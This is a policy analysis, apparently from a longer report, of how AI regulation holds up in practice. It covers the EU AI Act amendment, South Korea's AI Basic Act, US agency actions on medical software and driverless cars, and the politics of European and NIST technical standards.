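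The two sides disagree mainly about whether the original duties were worth having. Raposo is right that the amendment left most of those duties unchanged, since a company selling hiring software will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. But the delay matters to anyone such software rejects in the meantime, and because older systems are exempt, some of the lost protection will not come back. "Retreat" is also a fair word for the changes to staff training. It is too early to call the machinery changes a retreat, because the replacement rules could be just as strict.

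If Raposo is right, companies' objections to the content of the high-risk duties remain unanswered, and the companies have strong reason to raise them again before December 2027. A second postponement would strongly support the critics who see a retreat.

### Why the EU reopened its law so soon

The official explanation for the regulation is that the standards and many national authorities were not ready on time. That justifies moving the dates, but it doesn't explain why legislators relaxed the rules on staff training or lowered the maximum fines for mid-sized companies. Those changes fit a broader campaign to cut regulation.

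The European Parliament moved to the right in the June 2024 elections, as the Greens and liberals lost seats and parties right of centre gained them. That September Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a report on competitiveness that Europe was falling behind the United States largely because of its weak technology sector, and that heavy and overlapping digital rules were part of the reason. In November, three months after the AI Act entered into force, the EU's national leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The AI Act was one of many targets, as the Commission has since proposed ten packages to simplify laws on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the amendment.

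The elections can't be the whole explanation, because Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed weakening it. The outgoing Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, and the new one approved the amendment by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The totals don't show whether those who voted against the amendment wanted to keep the old dates or to cut more from the Act.

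In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, also asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission publicly refused within days, but in November it proposed a delay of up to sixteen months. It might have proposed the delay without their request, because the standards were still missing.

Lobbying is easier to see in how the Act treats products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators missed their target of late April 2026 because they disagreed about the Act's list of regulated products. Haynes notes that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Machinery, one of Germany's most important industries, was the only sector that legislators moved out of the Act's direct reach, which is the kind of result Olson's theory predicts.

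The US government objected to European technology rules too. Vice-President JD Vance criticised them at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. American pressure does not seem to have decided the outcome, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers, stayed in place, and the AI Office gained power over those same companies.

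### South Korea's change of president

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the election in June. The law took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026.

The change of government was an easier test of the law than it looks, because Lee's Democratic Party had voted for the law and already held a majority in the Assembly that passed it.

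South Korea's law also contains something any president could support. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of duties: transparency for generative and "high-impact" AI (roughly equivalent to "high-risk" in the EU), safety requirements for frontier models, and broader governance duties. But the law's full title puts the development of AI before trust in it. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the law also provided for a national committee under the president, a policy centre to support the industry and a safety research institute. A president who wants a larger AI industry can use most of these provisions.

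Lee's government kept the statute and its start date but enforced it lightly. In September 2025 the science ministry set "minimum necessary regulation" as the principle for the decree that would fill in the law's details, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports. The ministry also said it would impose no fines for at least a year. According to the International Trade Administration, a US agency that advises exporters, the ministry is also postponing investigations except in exceptional cases.

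IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the decree neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its scope. It quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which the article interprets as a shift from oversight to economic growth.

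This approach predates the change of president. The International Trade Administration also reported that the previous science minister had reaffirmed a policy of minimum regulation in April 2025, two months before Lee's election. Both governments wanted a law that placed few burdens on companies.

South Korea's law passes the first two parts of the survival test, since its text is in force and its duties began on time. Whether it passes the third is doubtful if IAPP is right about the decree. It fails the fourth for now, because the ministry has suspended most enforcement. Even under full enforcement, the penalties would be small. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) reports fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for a foreign company that fails to appoint a representative in the country. One threshold for that duty is yearly revenue of 1 trillion won, and the fine for a company that meets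 it would be at most 0.003 percent of its revenue.

Like the EU, South Korea was not ready for its own law. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the preparations made in 2025 as insufficient. The EU postponed the duties, while South Korea started them without penalties. The Korean approach gets companies used to the law sooner. The ministry can begin issuing fines without the Assembly's approval, but it can also extend the grace period on its own. In the EU, neither the Commission nor a national minister can change a date in the Act alone.

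### South Korea's amendments

The Assembly first amended the law on 30 December 2025, three weeks before it took effect. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) reports that the amendment combined nine bills and mainly gave a legal basis to initiatives the government had already announced, including the committee's new name.

Members proposed nine more amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Party did not reliably predict which members wanted stricter rules. A member of the conservative opposition proposed that the state designate and manage models that could threaten national security. Democratic Party members proposed limits on what AI agents may do and security reviews for public bodies, but also an exemption from labelling for simple photo edits. A member of the small Progressive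 Party proposed adding AI that manages workers to the high-impact class. Of the eight bills that 안 describes, five would add duties or protections, two would ease the rules for companies, and one would divide the labelling duty between developers and the services that use their models.

These were only proposals. Another amendment passed in October, but it dealt with data rather than safety. According to the news agency Newspim, it requires AI training data from government projects to be shared through a public hub.

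The Basic Act has also begun to shape how the government makes other laws. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend the Basic Act and existing laws before proposing new AI laws (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover, will get separate legislation. The decision to amend first is an early sign of policy feedback, because the more other rules depend on the Basic Act, the harder it would be to repeal. More ministries and industries will also have a reason to change it.

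The law's central terms are still unclear. At an event in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer 강지원 said that companies could not tell who had which duties. She also said that the law lacked adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating people when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). If the ministry starts issuing fines before it settles these questions, companies will have a strong case for extending the grace period.

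### How well framework statutes hold up

Neither law has yet faced a government that wanted to repeal it. The EU's procedures would make repeal difficult even after a large swing in a European Parliament election, because that election does not replace the national governments in the Council. South Korea has a single legislative chamber, so a president whose party controlled it could repeal the Basic Act much more easily. The Act's mild duties and support for industry may protect it better than South Korea's legislative procedure does.

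Lobbying is the more immediate danger. Companies that dislike a framework statute can weaken it without repeal by getting a later start date, a narrower definition or a year without inspections. They have obtained each of these in the EU or South Korea, although it is unclear how much was due to lobbying and how much to unprepared governments.

The EU and South Korean laws alone can't show how often framework statutes survive. Even if each had a 50 percent chance of repeal within its first two years, both would survive one time in four. Adding Colorado's 2024 framework statute, which its own supporters replaced within two years, still leaves too few laws to estimate a survival rate, and the three differ greatly in their penalties and legislatures. Better evidence will come in 2027, when South Korea's grace period could end as early as January and the EU's high-risk duties take effect in December.

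## Sectoral regulation by existing agencies

Sectoral regulation can rely on laws passed decades ago, while a framework statute needs legislators to vote for AI duties. Congress gave the federal government power over vehicle safety in 1966 and over medical devices in 1976, in laws that describe products and dangers rather than the technology inside the products. When a company sells software that steers a car or reads a medical scan, the agency in charge can apply those laws at once.

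When an agency regulates under existing law, veto points also work against opponents of regulation, because companies that want Congress to remove the agency's authority usually need 60 Senate votes. But the agency has to show that the old law's wording covers the new product, and its leaders have to want to act.

### What an agency can do

The table lists an agency's main tools, starting with those that take a later government the most work to undo.

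| Tool | What it does | How a later government undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rule | Binds every company in a field, usually after public comment | Another round of comment and reasons that can survive in court |
| Order | Makes named companies do something, such as report crashes | A new order, or letting the old one expire |
| Guidance | Tells companies how the agency reads the law, without binding them | A new document |
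| Enforcement action | Penalises one company or makes it recall a product | Not bringing the next case |
| Refusal or restriction of a permit | Keeps one company's product off the market, or off certain roads | Granting the permit |

Guidance and permit decisions are the easiest agency tools to reverse, but they can hurt a company most. Although guidance isn't binding, a permit decision can immediately stop part of a business.

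### Medical software that keeps changing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices before sale. If the maker later changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months.

The FDA lets makers of medical devices get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the maker describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and what their benefits and risks are. For example, a hypothetical company sells software that flags possible lung tumours. Its plan allows retraining on new scans if the new version still finds at least 92 percent of the tumours in a fixed test set. A version that finds 94 percent can go straight to hospitals,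 but the company cannot use the plan to release one that finds 90 percent, or a version for children, which the plan doesn't mention.

The FDA suggested this idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 (U.S. Code *§ 360e–4*). A change that follows an authorised plan needs no new application, but the device must be safe and effective without the change. A competitor seeking clearance by comparing its product with this device must use the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one. Otherwise, small unreviewed changes could build up from one product to the next.

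Guidance supplies most of the detail, including the plan's three parts and the kinds of change that suit it. In a January 2025 webinar on *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA staff stressed that plans are optional. The agency finished that guidance in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and the version it issued under Trump in August 2025 still recommends all three parts. Device makers had little reason to oppose it, since a plan reduces the number of applications they have to file. However, the statute allows the FDA to authorise plans but does not require it to, so a later commissioner could authorise far fewer without asking Congress.

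The FDA changed course more sharply on software that advises doctors. In 2016 Congress exempted this software from device regulation if it met four conditions, one of which is that doctors must be able to check the basis for a recommendation rather than rely mainly on the recommendation itself. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the exemption narrowly and generally counted software that offered a single recommendation or a risk score as a device.

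The FDA relaxed this in two guidance documents on 6 January 2026, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). It now chooses not to enforce the device rules against some of these products, such as software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and test results. Software that predicts the same trouble within 24 hours still needs review. The agency also widened its category of "general wellness" products to include some wearables that estimate blood pressure, although it had earlier sent WHOOP a warning letter over such a product. It did not ask for public comment on either document. The next day it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

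Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that many existing policies stayed and concludes that the revision is not fundamental deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry that nobody may have properly validated some of the risk scores doctors will now see. Covington is right about the legal framework, but the change is large for a patient whose doctor trusts a bad score, and the FDA made it without any change to the statute.

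The agency has been slower to write new guidance than to relax old guidance. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The draft was still unfinished in October 2026, when the agency made it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). For devices built on generative AI, it had only published a discussion paper, in August (FDA, 2026).

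### Crash reports for driverless cars

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or advanced driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Before the order, the agency often learned about such crashes late or not at all. NHTSA could issue it without a new law because an existing statute lets the agency require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions".

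The first amendment, in August 2021, changed little. The second, in 2023, included some changes that the industry had wanted from the start, according to Ballard Spahr (2023). After the 2024 election, the order seemed likely to disappear because one of Trump's transition teams had recommended scrapping it, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025). NHTSA kept the order but cut it back. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe the differences.

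| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death, hospital treatment or an injured road user such as a cyclist | Report within one day, update after ten | Report within five days, update only if certain facts change |
| Crash where the only serious result is a towed vehicle | Driverless cars and driver assistance | Driverless cars only |
| Minor crash of a driverless car | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage should exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved or the car hit something |
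| Month without a crash | Report required | No report |
| Estimated work for all companies | 31,319 hours a year | 19,208 hours a year |
| Source | NHTSA; Sidley | NHTSA; Sidley |

NHTSA had a decent case for the longer deadline. Companies had to keep staff on call on weekends and holidays to meet the one-day limit, while the agency's investigators often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to phone NHTSA about the worst crashes anyway. Dropping tow-away crashes from the reporting rules for driver-assistance systems is harder to justify, because a car too damaged to drive away has had a serious crash. That change helps companies such as Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, was working for the administration at the time, though that does not show he influenced the decision.

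The order therefore passes the first two parts of the survival test, because its text is in force and its duties started on time, but fails the third, because those duties are weaker than in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets a maximum penalty of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. In 2024 Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, agreed to pay $1.5 million after omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

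The order will expire in April 2028, three years after it was issued, unless NHTSA renews it, so the present administration could end crash reporting by letting it lapse. A formal rule would be more secure. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a planned rule that would also make companies report their fleet size and miles driven. Crash counts can mislead without those figures, since a company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has a much better record than one with 20 crashes in 2 million miles. In 2026, however, NHTSA was still seeking to extend its approval to collect reports under the order.

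### California's freeway bar

On 5 November 2026, three driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", repeated entry into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, and a separate incident in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

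The department could move this fast because a 2012 state law had put it in charge of driverless cars, and Waymo could not operate without its permission. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the department added a restriction to Waymo's deployment and testing permits. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), so the California restriction also affected passengers in Phoenix and Miami.

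The department decided quickly and may have been wrong. Waymo said the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions. But a temporary restriction is a sensible way to handle that uncertainty, because the department can lift it as easily as it imposed it. A department friendlier to the company could also lift it too early.

### Weakening a rule without repealing a law

A new president appoints new agency heads, who can rewrite guidance and decide which violations to pursue. The FDA did both in January 2026. A president can also cut staff. In March 2025 the US health department announced it would eliminate about 3,500 FDA jobs. It promised to spare reviewers and inspectors, but reviews also depend on the people who write policy and maintain databases.

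Formal rules take longer to undo, so delaying them is an attractive alternative. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a two-year extension of the deadline for a rule the Biden administration issued in spring 2024.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides a faster way to cancel recent federal rules. Both chambers can cancel a rule by simple majority if the president signs, with no need for 60 votes in the Senate. Congress normally has 60 legislative days to do this. If it adjourns before they run out, the next session gets a fresh period, as The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) explains. A new Congress can therefore cancel rules from roughly the last five months of the old administration. The emergency braking rule came out too early to be canceled this way.

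After Congress cancels a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form" unless a new law allows it, and courts may not review what Congress has done under the act, according to *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026). The act does not define "substantially the same form", so a cautious agency might avoid the whole subject.

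Congress cancelled only one rule under the Congressional Review Act before 2017. It has now cancelled 42, including 22 in 2025, and Trump signed 38 of the resolutions (Ballotpedia 2025). Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can still veto their resolutions, so neither party is likely to use the act much before the next presidential election. An AI safety rule that an agency finished in 2027 would be too old to cancel under the act by the time a new president took office, but one finished in late 2028 might not be.

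The act does not cover decisions about individual companies, such as refusing to approve a device. A formal rule is usually the hardest tool to undo, but it can be among the easiest for a few months after a change of government.

### What Loper Bright changed

In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* made it riskier for agencies to interpret old laws broadly. For forty years, under the Chevron doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still consider the agency's reasoning and must respect its choices where Congress clearly gave it discretion.

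The ruling hardly threatens the crash-reporting order, because the statute plainly lets NHTSA demand reports. Change plans for medical software are also fairly safe now that Congress has written them into law. The FDA has a weaker legal case for regulating generative AI that does much of a doctor's job, because its statute covers devices and states license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over such products. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop for their own use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

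*Loper Bright* in principle restrains an agency that reads its powers too narrowly as well as one that reads them too broadly, but in practice it restrains overreach more than inaction. The Supreme Court held in 1985, in a case about the FDA, that courts should generally not second-guess an agency's decision not to enforce. A patient who objects that the FDA has left a risk score alone will therefore find it much harder to sue than a company that objects to a rule that goes too far.

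### Whether regulators side with the industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which political scientists call capture. This can happen without bribes or promises of jobs. Officials who deal with one industry every day may come to see its problems as the important ones, especially if they never hear from the people the rules protect.

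The Federal Aviation Administration had decades of experience, but it relied on Boeing for much of its knowledge of the 737 MAX. It let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, including its automated flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed both Boeing and the agency's weak oversight.

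Closeness to an industry can also protect a regulator. In February 2025 the new administration dismissed many recently hired FDA staff, including people who reviewed medical devices. Within days, after the device makers' trade association objected, it asked some of them to return. The association's members pay fees that fund much of the review, and they cannot sell new products until the FDA completes it. The United States has no general AI regulator, so no comparable group of companies depends on one.

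The evidence of capture in AI rules is mixed. The crash-reporting order has moved towards what companies asked for, but NHTSA gave sound reasons for several of the changes. Business groups also have good access to the FDA. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) recounts that FDA officials joined a roundtable in July 2026, and that the organiser drew on the discussion when it lobbied the agency in October. Officials need some contact of this kind to understand the products. The January 2026 guidance is weaker evidence of capture than it seems, because Gonzalez and Newberger attribute it to the commissioner himself. A political appointee who wanted fewer rules would be a different problem from career officials who had grown too close to companies, and would need a different remedy.

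### The model that belongs to no sector

The main gap in sectoral regulation concerns general-purpose models. The FDA can act when a company sells a model for diagnosis, and NHTSA when a model drives a car. Neither has authority over a developer that is still training a model, or using it only inside the company. Yet some of the most serious risks could arise at that stage, when thieves could steal the model or the developer could lose control of it.

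The gap also makes ordinary faults harder to fix. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a school all buy products built on one model, which sometimes invents facts. Each sector's regulator may discover the fault and restrict the product it oversees, but may lack the power to make the developer repair the model. A company may also avoid medical device rules by not marketing its chatbot for medical use, even if the chatbot answers medical questions.

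Defenders reply that harm depends mostly on use. The same model can suggest a recipe or a drug dose, and a medical regulator understands the effects of a wrong dose far better than a general AI office does. Existing regulators also have inspectors and legal powers that a new body would need years to acquire. The British government adopted this view in a 2023 white paper, which asked regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields and without a new law. Labour ministers have kept the approach, arguing that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use.

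This reply is persuasive for hospitals and cars, where a regulator can keep a bad product away from the public regardless of who trained the model inside it. It does not address dangers that appear before there is a product, as British governments have partly conceded. In 2024 the Conservative government said every country would eventually need legislation to deal with AI's risks. Labour has not introduced the bill it promised, but it has asked for powers to inspect AI companies, which suggests its ministers do not think existing regulators can cover everything.

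## Technical standards and codes of practice

Inspectors need criteria to check an AI system against, and statutes seldom provide them. A phrase such as "acceptable risk" means little to an engineer until someone attaches a procedure or a number to it. Governments leave much of that work to standards bodies, whose members do not lose their seats in an election. This should make standards durable, but a standard has little force of its own. A government can change the law that refers to it, or rewrite a standard that one of its own agencies wrote.

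### How a voluntary document gains force

In the EU, the Commission starts by requesting a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has five working groups, where experts draft the text and try to reach consensus. The public can comment on the draft, and the national bodies then vote on the final version. The Commission checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has legal effect only after it is cited there, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. National governments and the European Parliament can still object afterwards.

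There are four main ways for a voluntary standard to gain force:

- **A law presumes that those who follow it comply.** Citation in the Official Journal has this effect under the AI Act.
- **A statute offers a defence to those who follow it.** Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme followed a recognised framework. The company has to prove this.
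- **Buyers demand it.** If hospitals will only buy from suppliers with a certificate, a supplier needs one even though no law requires it.
- **Courts and insurers treat it as reasonable care.** A company that ignored a well-known standard will find it harder to argue that it was careful.

Following a standard does not guarantee that a court will find a company careful. In a 1932 American case, judges held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either. Companies that follow a weak standard written by their own industry could similarly be held liable.

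For AI, there is much better evidence of legal presumptions and defences than of pressure from buyers and insurers. BSI, the British standards body, says in *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) that a new European AI standard can strengthen customers' confidence and "lower liability exposure", but BSI sells the standard.

### Europe's missing standards

The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and said in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026 (Euronews, 2025). In June the Commission updated the request with a new deadline of August, which the bodies also missed, according to the European Parliament.

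The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI published in 2023. The Commission found it unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

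In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The plan aimed to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were missing.

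The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the Commission cited it on 14 October. That was 41 months after the original request. The other standards were still in development in October, so a company that sells hiring software could rely on a standard for its internal procedures, but not yet for the AI Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and training data.

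### Obstruction or lack of capacity

If a law cannot take effect until technical standards are finished, its opponents have another way to delay it. They can prolong debate in the standards committee without persuading any legislators. The law can also be delayed without opposition if the committee has too much work.

The evidence from the EU suggests that the standards were late because of a lack of capacity. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to complex subjects, limited resources, a tight timetable and requirements that no international standard had covered. It also mentions the work of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation. The problems officials found in February 2025 also look like those of an overstretched committee. Even a fairly competent committee would have struggled to deliver everything on time. If it had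 to produce ten standards, each with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the deadline, the chance of all ten meeting it would be only 11 percent.

There is evidence that companies tried to shape the standards, but not that they tried to delay them. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said that many participants preferred standards based on good practice to enforceable requirements. His comment appears in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that counted the Commission's meetings with lobbyists. A long argument over how strict a standard should be will delay it even if nobody wants a delay. Because the committee keeps its minutes private, outsiders would have trouble detecting deliberate delay, so the lack of evidence for it is less reassuring than it would be in an open process.

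The Commission could have relied less on the committee, because the AI Act lets it write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 it said it was not planning to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Companies can comply with the Act without a standard, but they then have to work out what the law requires and risk getting it wrong.

### Who sits on the committee

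Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people on LinkedIn and other online sources who said they were involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 (38 percent) represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society groups.

Corporate Europe Observatory also looked at national AI standards committees in three countries, Euronews reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025). In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry was still in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical work. A year later, however, the Commission cited a questionnaire from the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, which gave a different result.

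| Who was counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 143 JTC 21 members found online | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | Corporate Europe Observatory |
| National AI standards committees | Corporate interests 56% in France, 50% in the UK, 58% in the Netherlands | Kroet |
| JTC 21's registered members, over 200 | Industry in the majority; no exact figure | European Commission |
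| JTC 21 experts, by a questionnaire launched in March 2025 | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents more than half | European Commission |

Consultants may explain much of the disagreement. Moving the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample out of the industry group lowers industry's share from 55 percent to 38 percent. The questionnaire had a category for "independents", and some consultants may have chosen it. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with industry because they do not have to disclose their clients, and its sources suggested that large companies pay some of them to speak in countries where those companies have no office.

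Both methods could also be biased. People who build a career on standards are more likely to mention the committee on LinkedIn, and people who care about diversity are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The total number of contributing experts is uncertain too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) puts it at over 1,000, but that includes people who work through the national bodies.

Counting seats may also understate the influence of large companies, because a company can join the national standards body in every EU country where it has a branch. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and seemed to show a consensus, but "they all have the same line manager". Smaller organisations can't do this, and the EU pays some of them to take part. It gives the consumer body ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation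 €366,000, for work across all subjects.

However, the only finished standard is not a clear case of corporate control. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that wrote it. ANEC took part from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC told the European Ombudsman's inquiry that their rules keep working documents internal, but that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the European Commission but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*,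 2026).

The dispute over seats matters more for AI than it would for lifts or toys, because the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights. Engineers from industry are qualified to say how to measure an error rate, but they have no special authority to decide how much worse a hiring system may treat one group than another. Standards also tend to specify steps rather than results. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that a company could complete every required step for finding bias and still sell a biased system.

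### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. The Commission relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Independent experts started work on the code in autumn 2024, with contributions from about a thousand people and organisations. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of the most capable models.

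By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that they do.

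A company that follows the code does not get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. The Act reserves that presumption for standards that have gone through the formal process and been published in the Official Journal. If a developer tests a model exactly as the code recommends and the AI Office later decides that the tests were inadequate, the developer can use the code as evidence that it complied, but the AI Office does not have to presume that it did.

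The Commission could strengthen the code by approving it through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give it "general validity" across the EU. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into, among other things, how the Commission decides whether to do this, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

The code took less than ten months to write, about a quarter of the time one harmonised standard took. Lobbyists still tried to influence it. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process". Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests that the companies did not get everything they disliked removed.

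### The NIST framework and the states that rely on it

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's legal presumption, so its best-known AI standard gains force in other ways. In a 2020 law, Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published it in January 2023. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out who a system could affect, tests the system and decides what to do about the problems it finds. The framework does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

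The Trump administration kept the NIST framework but, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. As with the OMB memoranda, Congress required the framework by law but left its contents largely to the executive.

Several state laws refer to NIST's work:

- Texas offers a defence to some companies that follow the framework.
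- Colorado's 2024 act offered a similar defence, but legislators repealed it before it applied.
- Montana requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a risk management policy that takes account of the NIST framework or a comparable standard.
- California's SB 53 does not make companies follow the NIST framework, but large frontier developers must explain how they incorporate national and international standards.

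The Texas, Colorado and Montana laws all refer to the latest version of NIST's guidance. This saves legislators from amending a law whenever the guidance improves, but it lets a president change what counts as good practice in Texas without a vote by the state's legislators. If NIST dropped its advice on bias, a company could stop following that advice and keep its defence. Naming a fixed version would prevent this, but that version would soon go out of date. Because these laws also accept other recognised frameworks, a weaker NIST document would not force a company to do less.

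### The American institute's two new names

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Biden-era AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie writes for Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission continued (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

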